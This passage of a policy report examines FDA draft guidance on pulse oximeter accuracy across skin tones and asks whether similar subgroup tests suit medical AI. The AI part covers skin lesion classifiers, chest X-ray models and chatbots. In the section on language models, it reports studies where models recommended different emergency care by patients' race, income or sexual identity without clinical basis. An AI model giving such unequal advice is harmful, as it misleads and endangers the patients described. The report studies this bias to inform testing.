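The proposal also makes the Arms criterion stricter. In 2022 the FDA's advisers suggested lowering the 3% limit. The agency kept the limit but now wants the upper end of the confidence interval to be below it. Lipnick's group expects many devices with an Arms of 2.5% to 3%, which passed before, to fail.

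### Labels and products already on sale

A manufacturer that meets the criteria could state prominently on the package that its oximeter performs "comparably across groups of individuals with a wide variety of skin tones". For prescription devices, the instructions should also give the bias in each of the three MST groups, with its confidence interval. For oximeters sold without a prescription, the instructions should explain in plain language how the study showed accuracy across skin tones, but the FDA does not list the bias figures among its recommendations. Someone using an oximeter at home may therefore not learn how much its bias differed between groups.

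Writing for the consumer group Public Citizen, Abrams (2025) proposes in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* that the label instead give the average difference between people with very light and very dark skin, and the number of people and readings it is based on. This would be more informative than "comparably", which could describe an oximeter with no gap or one with a gap of a full point. He also objects that the FDA's sample warnings mention skin tone only after routine advice, such as a reminder that only a professional can diagnose a medical condition.

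Lipnick's group doubts that clinicians will read package inserts. It would rather put a mark on the device itself, with the date of clearance and a code that links to the results.

Under the draft, manufacturers of oximeters already on sale should also gather data. They can run a new laboratory study or, in some cases, use data from ordinary care. They would have to meet only the second and third criteria, and would send the results to the FDA in a new 510(k) submission. If only the labeling has changed, the agency generally intends to finish reviewing the data within 30 days. It also plans to publish a list of oximeters labeled as having passed.

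The draft sets no deadline for these steps, and an older oximeter can stay on sale without a new study. If it were missing from the list, buyers couldn't tell whether it had failed the test or never been tested. The main pressure on manufacturers to do the study would come from buyers, such as hospitals that bought only listed products. However, Lipnick's group advises caution in using the list this way because laboratory results may not carry over to patients.

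### Whether the margins are small enough

The draft was generally well received. The California Attorney General (2025) called it an important step, and Lipnick's group considers it a significant improvement. The disagreements are mostly about how large a gap to allow, what the test will cost and how much it reveals about sick patients.

A gap of 1.5 points can matter a lot near a treatment threshold. Suppose an oximeter's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a patient's true saturation is 92%. If the oximeter has no bias, it will read above 94% about 16% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, that rises to 40%.

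The English study found the same problem in practice, where oximeters with gaps of no more than 1.5 points missed low oxygen at least twice as often on dark skin. Martin and colleagues point out that the FDA would accept differences of about this size, and they suggest that stricter limits may be necessary. Lipnick's group adds that the FDA based its limits largely on preliminary data from only one or two oximeters.

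However, stricter limits would require larger studies. For a product with no gap, halving the limit from 1.5 to 0.75 points would require a confidence interval half as wide, which takes about four times as many participants. A regulator can't easily satisfy both those who want a tighter margin and those who want a cheaper test. One compromise would be to keep the limit but publish the estimated gap, as Abrams suggests, so that buyers could choose products with smaller gaps. Another would be to report how often each oximeter misses low oxygen in each group. Patients and doctors need to know this, and neither bias nor Arms shows it directly.

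### Cost and access

Lipnick's group is most concerned about the recommendation to test 150 participants. It writes that everyone agrees ten was too few, but there is no consensus on the right number, which depends on how consistent each product is. Few laboratories can run these studies, so perhaps only one or two manufacturers could complete them soon. Those companies might prefer to test new models and push hospitals to buy expensive replacements. If prices rose or fewer oximeters were available, some patients would be worse off than with an imperfect device.

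The group's alternative is an adaptive study, in which the manufacturer adjusts the number of participants as results come in. The FDA's draft says this can be useful when a product's accuracy or variability is uncertain. But the draft recommends 150 or more participants and gives no minimum for adaptive studies, so a manufacturer cannot tell how far below 150 it could go. Stating a minimum would probably answer much of the group's objection.

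Abrams replies to the cost argument with test results from the San Francisco laboratory where Lipnick works. By March 2025 the laboratory had tested 33 oximeters that cost between $10 and $5,999. Price had little to do with accuracy, and several cheap models did as well as expensive ones. Thirteen of the 33 failed even the 2013 standard. This is good evidence that an accurate oximeter can be cheap to make, but it does not show that a small manufacturer could afford a study of 150 people. The results are also for overall accuracy, which can be good even when a product is much less accurate for some skin tones than others.

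The concern about access is greatest in poorer countries. According to Lipnick's group, health workers there often use inexpensive oximeters that the FDA has never cleared. The draft would not apply to those devices directly, though it could still raise the price of cleared products or reduce the choice. But many of these countries have large populations with dark skin, who have the most to gain from a better test. In *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the Lancet Global Health Commission on medical oxygen security says that low-quality oximeters that are inaccurate on dark skin are a problem that needs further action. It also says that poorer countries are underrepresented on the bodies that write international standards.

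### Healthy volunteers with warm hands

The test still takes place in healthy people, although oximeters seem to do worst in patients who have both dark skin and poor circulation. Manufacturers commonly warm participants' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal. Lipnick's group says this can make a device look better than it would be in practice, and cites some evidence that it may hide differences between skin tones. The FDA would have manufacturers report the range of signal strength in the study but would not stop them from warming hands, which the group calls a major missed opportunity.

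The draft includes a check of how the oximeter performs when circulation is poor, in which the manufacturer can connect it to a simulator that produces a weak pulse. But a simulator has no skin, so it cannot show what happens when a weak pulse and dark skin occur together. The FDA says elsewhere in the draft that such simulators are not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy.

The FDA notes that a laboratory study is likely to cover a wider range of saturations than a study of patients, because investigators can lower a volunteer's oxygen deliberately. In the English study, only 16% of the blood samples from critically ill patients had a saturation of 92% or less, so it provided little evidence about the 70–85% range. Lipnick's group accepts that patient trials are hard to run, and suggests making the laboratory protocol more like hospital conditions. Testing some volunteers without warming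 their hands would be an obvious start, and it would need no additional participants.

### Where the draft stands

The guidance is still a draft, but it has moved up the FDA's agenda. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a document on oximeters only as "under construction", below both the A-list of priorities and the B-list of documents to publish as resources permit. Taylor reported that the guidance is in the second tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, but this does not commit the FDA to finishing it.

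Even a final version would be only a recommendation. When the draft came out, KTVZ reported that Theodore Iwashyna of Johns Hopkins University and others worried that manufacturers would not fully comply, because so few appeared to have followed the 2013 guidance.

The International Organization for Standardization has also revised its oximeter standard. The oximeter maker Medtronic said in June 2026 that the new edition, ISO 80601-2-61:2026, had recently come out. A 2025 draft of the revision called for at least 24 participants, including six in the three darkest MST categories and six in the lightest ones, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. This would improve on the previous edition, but it is far less than the FDA proposes. If groups of 38 people give a confidence interval of plus or minus 0.6 points, groups of six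 would give about plus or minus 1.5. A study of that size could rarely show that a gap is below the FDA's limit, even for a product with no gap.

Three large manufacturers announced FDA clearances for new oximeter technology in 2026. Medtronic did so in June and said its studies had included people across the full range of skin tones, which meets a demand for inclusion but is not a result for each group. In July, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reported an Arms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for the sensor. Masimo (2026) announced the clearance of its smartSET technology in October.

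Even a product with an Arms of 1.6% could fail the FDA's skin tone criteria. For example, an oximeter could have no bias in 70% of readings but read 1.9 points too high on average in the 30% from people with dark skin, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points in both groups. Its overall Arms would be 1.6%, but the gap between the groups would exceed the 1.5-point limit. These announcements therefore don't show whether the three products would pass. A hospital considering one should check the FDA's public summary for the bias in each MST group and its confidence interval, and ask the manufacturer for any of those figures that are missing.

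## Deciding whether the oximeter model fits an AI system

The case for extending the skin tone test to AI is an argument from precedent. Oximeters turned out to need such a test, medical AI is similar in the ways that matter, and so medical AI needs one too. The similarity depends on five premises, all of which hold at least roughly for oximeters:

1. An average can hide a large error in one group.
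2. The error harms patients.
3. Investigators can tell who belongs to which group.
4. They can measure the right answer independently of the product.
5. A result from before sale predicts how the product performs in use.

For medical AI, there is good evidence for the first premise. The fourth and fifth hold only for some products, so whether the oximeter model fits has to be decided separately for each product.

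### Skin image classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They collected 656 photographs of biopsied skin lesions from Stanford clinics, a set they called Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). They matched patients with dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) to patients with light skin (types I and II) by diagnosis, age and sex, and ran three existing algorithms on the photographs.

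The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1.

| Algorithm | AUROC, light skin | AUROC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
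| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | Poor | Poor |

ModelDerm detected about 6 of the 48 cancers on dark skin. In earlier tests on other images, the same three algorithms had reached AUROCs of around 0.9, so readers could not have predicted this result from the published averages.

These algorithms are old, and results from later studies are less consistent. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, tested five classifiers on 167 images from Bogotá, and all five did worse on types IV to VI. But Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, found no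 clear pattern in four consumer apps, including a now-outdated version of ChatGPT. Average sensitivity was 43% on light skin, 56% on medium skin and 41% on dark skin, but each group had only 17 cancers, too few to reliably show a pattern.

Two other studies suggest that skin tone may not be the main problem. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 Californian clinics. Errors depended on the patient's skin condition, not on age, sex or skin type. However, only 63 cases involved patients with skin types V or VI, so the study could easily have missed a gap between skin types.

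Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of disease type and skin tone directly in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. A model trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across categories) of 0.62 when sorting cancers and similar growths, but 0.21 when sorting mostly unfamiliar conditions such as eczema and infections. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 for the four models they tested, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

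That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the skin tone test had two possible answers and the others had seven or eight. Guessing would score 0.5 on the skin tone test and about 0.13 on the others. As a share of the range between guessing and a perfect score on each test, the cancer model's score fell by about half on unfamiliar diseases, and the skin tone gap was a little over a quarter. Disease still had the larger effect, but the effect of skin tone was not trivial. With only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance could also account for some of the skin tone gap.

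A gap by skin tone is therefore common in these programs but not universal, which is a reason to test each product, as with oximeters. A subgroup report for a skin classifier should also compare groups with a similar mix of diseases. Otherwise a group with more eczema and fewer melanomas could have worse results for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

### Chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 X-rays. They counted how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient who had one. In the collection from a Boston hospital, the only one with data on race, the models made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.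 In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, they made it more often for men and people over 80, though the figure for the oldest group came from very few images.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the models weren't simply less accurate for them. Such a model gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a threshold. If one group's scores are lower overall, the model will miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms, even if it separates sick from healthy people equally well in both.

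*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 117 models in two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups. But the false alarm rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. In the typical model at the first hospital, the race group with the highest false alarm rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 unaffected X-rays than the group with the lowest. At the second hospital, the difference was 6 per 100.

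Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 28% of unaffected X-rays from White patients and 13% of those from Hispanic patients. It caught the finding in 70% of affected White patients and 50% of affected Hispanic patients. Across all ages, the race differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant. The study could have missed AUROC differences of up to about 0.08, so it doesn't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group.

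An oximeter that reads 2 points too high on dark skin still ranks those patients correctly from lowest to highest oxygen, but it misses more of the people below a treatment threshold. Arms (root-mean-square error) failed to reveal this in oximeters, and AUROC can fail to reveal a similar problem in AI because it measures only ranking. A subgroup report therefore needs sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that hospitals will use.

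Averages can also create an apparent gap between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different mixes of patients, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races.

Doctors' error rates also differ between patient groups, so a gap in an AI system's performance may be no worse than what patients already face. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared one chest X-ray model with three radiologists on 666 images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists overall, but the share of disease it missed differed more between groups. The comparison by race is uncertain because only about 5% of the images in the full collection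 come from Black patients. If the test set had a similar share, it included about 36 such images.

### From wrong answers to harm

In hospital records, patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed were treated later and returned more often. The imaging studies above have no comparable evidence, because researchers ran the programs on stored images and the results did not affect anyone's care. In practice, a doctor may overrule a wrong answer, or may trust it and stop looking.

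A regulator should probably not wait for outcome data. Jubran and Tobin first warned about oximeters in 1990, and the study of delayed COVID-19 treatment came 33 years later. Errors by some AI products also lead to harm more directly. A 1.5-point error in oxygen saturation matters only near a threshold, whereas a missed melanoma is dangerous for any patient. Morales-Forero and colleagues note that melanoma is much rarer in people with darker skin (0.9 cases per 100,000, compared with 22), but that those who get it are more likely to die of it because they are diagnosed late.

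The argument is weaker for products whose output has little effect on care. If a program only reorders X-rays that a radiologist will read within the hour anyway, a moderate performance gap between patient groups may do no harm.

### Optics and learned correlations

The FDA had a good idea from physics of where to look for oximeter errors: on dark skin and at low saturation. AI models, however, learn from examples and can pick up features that accompany a disease in the training data but have nothing to do with it. In *RadDiff* (2026), researchers trained a model on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third of them from Asian patients. The model still missed more disease in Asian than in White patients and relied on contextual features of the images instead of anatomy.

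It is hard to predict which groups such correlations will affect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* that chest X-ray models whose internal features contained more information about age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps between groups. But learned features can't fully explain the gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the image-processing part of their models with an untrained one that had random settings, the race gap in false alarms within hospitals stayed at about 9 per 100.

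Skin tone may not be the right variable for every task on skin images. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of programs that trace the outline of a lesion had little relation to overall skin tone and a stronger relation to the colour difference between the lesion and the surrounding skin.

A performance test can still reveal a gap between patient groups when no one understands the cause. The optical explanation for oximeter errors is also incomplete. Without a theory, a regulator lacks guidance on which conditions to test, but it can compensate by testing under more of them, with different hospitals, cameras and diseases.

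A performance gap that a model learned from its training data can also be easier to fix than one caused by optics. When Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm on DDI images, its AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, which closed the gap. The training and test images came from the same clinics, though, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### A blood sample and a doctor's opinion

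An oximeter study checks the device against a blood measurement that doesn't depend on the patient's skin colour. Many AI studies instead compare the program with doctors' judgments, and doctors can make the same mistake as the program.

Daneshjou and colleagues measured this by asking three dermatologists to judge the DDI photographs. By majority vote, they recognized 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Suppose a developer trains a program that copies these dermatologists perfectly, and tests it on 100 cancers in each group:

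| Reference | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' opinion | 72 of 72 (100%) | 59 of 59 (100%) | None |
| Biopsy | 72 of 100 (72%) | 59 of 100 (59%) | 13 points |

With the wrong reference, the program would pass any non-disparity margin. It would be like testing one oximeter against another with the same fault.

Doctors don't agree on the diagnosis of many skin conditions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) examined 78 relatively hard cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed from patients' own photographs. A dermatologist's first choice matched the consensus of the other two only 28.6% of the time. One inexpensive general AI model scored 29.1%. A regulator could learn very little about skin tone gaps by comparing an AI system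 with diagnoses this inconsistent.

The chest X-ray studies have a related weakness. The labels in the large collections come mostly from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may already contain the bias their study was trying to measure. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) partly addresses this problem. Eight radiologists read X-rays from 500 patients, and their rate of disagreement with the majority was similar across patient groups (for example, 9.3% for men and 9.6% for white patients). The researchers concluded that label errors probably contribute little to the gaps.

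But the concern is an error that the radiologists share, which disagreement between them doesn't measure. If eight radiologists all overlooked the same sign in the same patient group, they would agree with each other perfectly.

Developers can often find a reference that doesn't depend on the doctor's first impression, such as a biopsy, a more detailed scan or the patient's condition some months later. These references have gaps too. For example, doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, so the DDI dataset has few obviously harmless ones. Where no independent reference exists, a regulator can still require results by patient group, but setting a pass mark would give false assurance.

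### Which groups to test

The oximeter draft compares three groups, but an AI system might work poorly for women, older people, people with a rare condition, people with cheap phones, or some combination of these. Three bands of skin tone, two sexes and four age bands already make 24 combinations. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that patients in two underserved groups often had higher rates of missed disease than patients in one.

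A longer list of groups also produces more false findings. The measured difference between the best and worst groups is almost never zero, even when the program works equally well for everyone. At the Boston hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median race gap in AUROC of 0.060, but chance alone would have produced 0.046.

Skin tone is not the only patient characteristic that affects an oximeter's accuracy, since poor circulation does too. For both oximeters and AI systems, the practical approach is to choose a short list of characteristics in advance for each type of product, based on what is likely to affect its accuracy. Skin tone clearly belongs on the list for photographs of skin. For chest X-rays, age may deserve more attention than it gets. The typical race gap in AUROC was not significant within hospitals, but Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age gaps in 64 of their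 117 models. Developers can also examine other groups and report those results as exploratory.

Testers must also know which group each patient belongs to. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections in that study recorded race, and in the Californian skin study more than a quarter of cases had no recorded skin type. Guessing skin type from photographs afterwards is unreliable. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI system and a dermatologist chose the same Fitzpatrick type for only 46% of pictures, and the same band for 67% when the types were grouped into three. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that how finely they divided the scale affected both the performance and the bias of their classifiers.

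A new study can avoid most of this, but developers test many AI products on old records.

### New hospitals and new versions

A program that shows almost no gap between groups in the developer's own data may show a larger one elsewhere. In a 2023 study, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using various methods to reduce gaps between groups, and then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate overall in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but small gaps carried over less consistently. The study covered 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic. In 5 of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another 3 the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

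In a separate example, a model trained on Stanford data had almost no gap between women and men at Stanford, but in Boston its rate of wrongly reporting "no finding" was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men.

Performance also depends on the setting. Tjiu and Lu found an average AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphones. The best entry in a 2019 competition for skin lesion algorithms scored 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a more realistic set, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*.

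The most serious weakness in the analogy is that an AI model's performance may not carry over from one hospital to another. The oximeter test has a milder version of this problem, because healthy volunteers with warm hands don't represent very sick patients. But the physics of light in a finger is the same in Boston and Stanford, while the patients, machines and habits that an AI model has learned from may differ between them. A test before sale can still keep out products that fail under favourable conditions. To support a stronger claim, it should cover several hospitals that took no part in training and report results for each separately. The buyer should then test the model again locally.

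AI products also change more often than oximeters do, and the performance gap between patient groups can change even without a new version. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers added example cases to the prompt of a small image-and-text model that was judging skin lesions. Without retraining, its performance improved for patients with darker skin and worsened for patients with lighter skin. A result therefore applies to one version with one prompt, just as an oximeter result applies to one combination of monitor and sensor.

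AI is easier to regulate than oximeters in one respect, because a developer can rerun a new version of a program on stored images, whereas a new oximeter study needs volunteers, gas mixtures and arterial blood. Kunwor and colleagues ran their whole comparison of four models on free cloud computers. The main risk is that developers who reuse the same test images will gradually tune their products to them, so an independent body would have to keep some images secret.

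### One reading and many kinds of advice

An oximeter gives a single number, but a language model can suggest a diagnosis, recommend a scan, explain a drug or reassure a worried parent. The model therefore has no single error rate for a regulator to compare between groups.

Researchers have developed a different kind of test for these systems. They write a medical case, change only the description of the patient, and see whether the advice changes. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest of the tests discussed here. Mount Sinai researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

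*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All the models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

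The size and direction of such differences depend on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports on three Chinese models. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when it wrote teaching cases. Instructions to avoid bias may help, but Bhansali (2025) found that some socioeconomic disparities remained and that the effect varied by model. All of these models are at least a year old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

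This method has a large advantage over the oximeter test because the same case appears in every version, so the groups cannot differ in how sick they are, and nobody has to recruit patients. It is also more precise. Suppose a model gives correct emergency advice in 470 of 500 cases when the patient is described as white and in 455 when the patient is described as Black, and 450 of the cases are correct in both versions. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5. If each group had 500 separate cases and the results were the same, the interval would run from just below 0 to 6, so chance could explain the gap.

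The main limitation is that a difference alone doesn't show which answer is right. If the AI system refers Black patients urgently more often, it could be referring too many of them or too few of everyone else. The method also detects only what the system does with an explicit label, so it doesn't measure how well the system interprets a photograph of dark skin or a message in a non-standard dialect. To get closer to the oximeter model, a regulator would have to choose particular tasks, write cases with a known correct answer and measure errors in each group.

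The FDA may be moving in that direction. In 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by October 19. The paper describes a possible "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors, in which developers would test a product on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use.

### A short test of fit, applied to three products

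A regulator deciding whether to copy the oximeter model could ask five questions about a product:

1. Does it give a defined output for a stated use? If not, the regulator has to pick out specific tasks and judge each one separately.
2. Would a particular error plausibly harm patients? If not, including the relevant groups in the study may be enough.
3. Can investigators record the relevant groups reliably? If not, the developer needs better data before any result by group means much.
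4. Is there a reference that doesn't share the product's likely errors? If not, the regulator can require reporting but shouldn't set a pass mark.
5. Will the result carry over to the places and versions in which people use the product? If not, someone has to repeat the test on site and after updates.

The full oximeter model, with a minimum level of performance in each group and a non-disparity margin, suits a product with five positive answers. Few products will get five positive answers without conditions.

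| Question | Skin lesion classifier | Hospital deterioration score | General chatbot asked for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined output and use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful error | A missed cancer | A late or missing alarm | Varies by question |
| Groups recorded | Yes, in a new study | Age and sex usually, skin tone rarely | Only in written test cases |
| Independent reference | Biopsy | Depends on the outcome chosen | For some questions |
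| Result carries over | To similar cameras and clinics | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The **skin lesion classifier** fits best. It has one task, the harm from an error is obvious, and a biopsy is nearly as good a reference as the blood sample used to test an oximeter. A regulator could reasonably require a minimum sensitivity and specificity in each skin tone group and limit how much they differ between groups. The developer should follow up lesions that nobody biopsied, and the approval should cover only the kinds of camera and clinic in the study. The main obstacle is finding enough cancers on dark skin. *Man, Machine, or Both?* notes that when the FDA authorized DermaSensor for primary care in 2024, it warned that there was little data on sensitivity for skin types IV to VI.

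A **hospital deterioration score** is software that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of a crisis, such as a cardiac arrest, in the next hours or days. Like an oximeter, it gives one number, but the outcome used to check that number needs to be chosen carefully. If the developer uses transfers to intensive care as the outcome, and staff are slower to transfer some patients, the score can reproduce that delay and still look accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a similar problem with algorithms that use a patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. If a group gets less care for the same illness, its costs are lower, and the algorithm will rate its members as healthier than they are. Deaths and cardiac arrests are safer outcomes, although the care patients receive affects these too.

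The inputs can also be wrong. Many such scores use the oximeter reading, so the calculation might use 93% for a patient with dark skin whose true saturation is 90%. Even a perfect formula would then underestimate the risk. Once the score is in use, staff respond to its alarms, and a patient they treat in time looks like a false alarm in the data. Before sale, a regulator should require results by group from several hospitals, using outcomes that depend as little as possible on staff decisions. It should then repeat the check in each hospital that adopts the score. A single national margin would be hard to justify until those local results are available.

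The **general chatbot** fails the first question, so no pass mark could cover all of its medical advice. A regulator with authority over it could still select a few tasks in which errors are dangerous and doctors agree on the answer, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. The developer would test each case with different patient descriptions and report the share of correct answers for each group. A minimum and a margin make sense for these tasks. For open-ended questions, such as whether to try therapy or medication first, the regulator could ask the developer to report how much the advice changes with the patient's background, and have clinicians judge whether the changes are justified.

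## Designing a subgroup test for an AI system

A regulator that wants results by group has to decide which groups to compare, how to record who belongs to them, what to measure and how large a gap to accept. If it leaves these choices open, most developers will probably report very little. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 published validation studies of radiology products. Only 77 reported both the number of patients and the product's performance for a group defined by sex, age or race, and there was no clear improvement over time.

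An overall figure puts only a loose limit on how badly a product can do in one group. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest possible sensitivity:

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / (the group's share of cases)

If a product detects 84% of cases overall and women make up 47% of the cases, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. It could miss every case in a group that makes up 14% of the cases.

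### Choosing the groups

The best groups to test are those for which someone can name a likely cause of error, as with skin tone in photographs of skin. The cause can also lie in the equipment or the anatomy. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program on the mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and reported results by X-ray manufacturer and breast density as well as by age, ethnicity and local deprivation.

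Race, sex, age and disability usually belong in a subgroup test even when there is no known reason for the system to perform differently across these groups. Anti-discrimination laws commonly protect these characteristics, and it is hard to predict which groups a model's learned correlations will affect.

Developers should settle the main list of groups to test before seeing any results, as STANDING Together recommends. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the recommendations of this international project on health datasets, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Developers should draw on published evidence, clinical experts and people with relevant experience to identify groups at risk of worse performance or harm. They should then check other groups in case they overlooked one.

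Software can do some of that checking by searching a model's errors for groups on which it performs badly. *FairTree* (2026) tests one such method on simulated data. With 500 cases in total, one version had a good chance of detecting a real difference even when the smaller group had 100 members, while another had a poor chance whatever the smaller group's size. Such a search will also turn up groups that did badly by chance, so the developer should use data from new patients to confirm anything it finds.

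Combinations of characteristics are the hardest to test. Suppose a study has 2,000 cancers, 10% of them in people with dark skin. If half of those people are women and 30% of those women are over 65, the study has only 30 cancers in dark-skinned women over 65. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines how much similarly accurate clinical models disagree about the same patients. Its data were sufficient for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

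A developer can work out in advance what a test on a small group could detect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a result must be, in a group of a given size, to count as evidence of a disparity. If the program normally finds 90% of cancers, it would have to miss at least 7 of the 30, for a sensitivity of 77% or lower, before chance alone would explain that many misses less than 5% of the time. The test would usually fail to detect a smaller shortfall.

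A regulator should therefore set pass marks only for groups that the study can realistically fill, and ask for the other results without one.

### Recording who belongs to each group

STANDING Together has 18 recommendations for people who compile health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Several concern group membership:

- People should describe themselves where possible. If someone else assigned the category, or a computer did, the documentation should explain how and why.
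- It should disclose any merging of categories, such as the combination of several ethnic groups into one.
- It should give the share of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and show whether data are missing more often in some groups.
- If a characteristic could identify or endanger people, the dataset should give totals instead of individual entries.

European data protection law also restricts the use of such information. The recommendations are voluntary, but Alderman and colleagues note that a regulator could make them mandatory.

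Hospital records of race are often less accurate than self-report. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared the records of 4,333 children with what their parents said. The recorded race matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. One cause, described in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, is that clerks sometimes judge a patient's race from a surname or appearance.

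These errors tend to shrink a measured gap, especially for small groups, because each recorded group contains some members of the others. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. Suppose a program's true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 90% in everyone else, and records identify group membership with the same accuracy as in that comparison. If the group has 20% of the cancers, the measured gap falls from 10 points to 8.7. If it has only 2%, the gap falls to 5.4, because nearly half of the people recorded as members are not members.

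Where race is missing, analysts sometimes infer it from a person's name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked this practice against self-reported race, using North Carolina voter records and local car insurance prices. Wrong inferences put some people in the wrong group, which by itself shrinks the measured gap. But the errors depend on the neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth, which are also related to the outcome, so the measured gap can instead be too large, and this makes inferred race a poor basis for a pass mark.

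The accuracy of skin tone labels depends on whether someone assesses the patient in person. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, compared several methods on 64 patients. They scored agreement on a scale where about 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

| Method | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-measuring instrument | Repeat readings | 0.98 |
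| Monk Skin Tone (MST) rating in person | A second rater | 0.75 |
| MST rating from standardized body photographs | A rating in person | 0.61 to 0.66, depending on lighting |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) calculated from close-up images of skin without lesions | The instrument | 0.00 to 0.19 |

Ratings from photographs taken in white light were on average 0.7 of a step too light on the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, which would move some people out of the darkest group.

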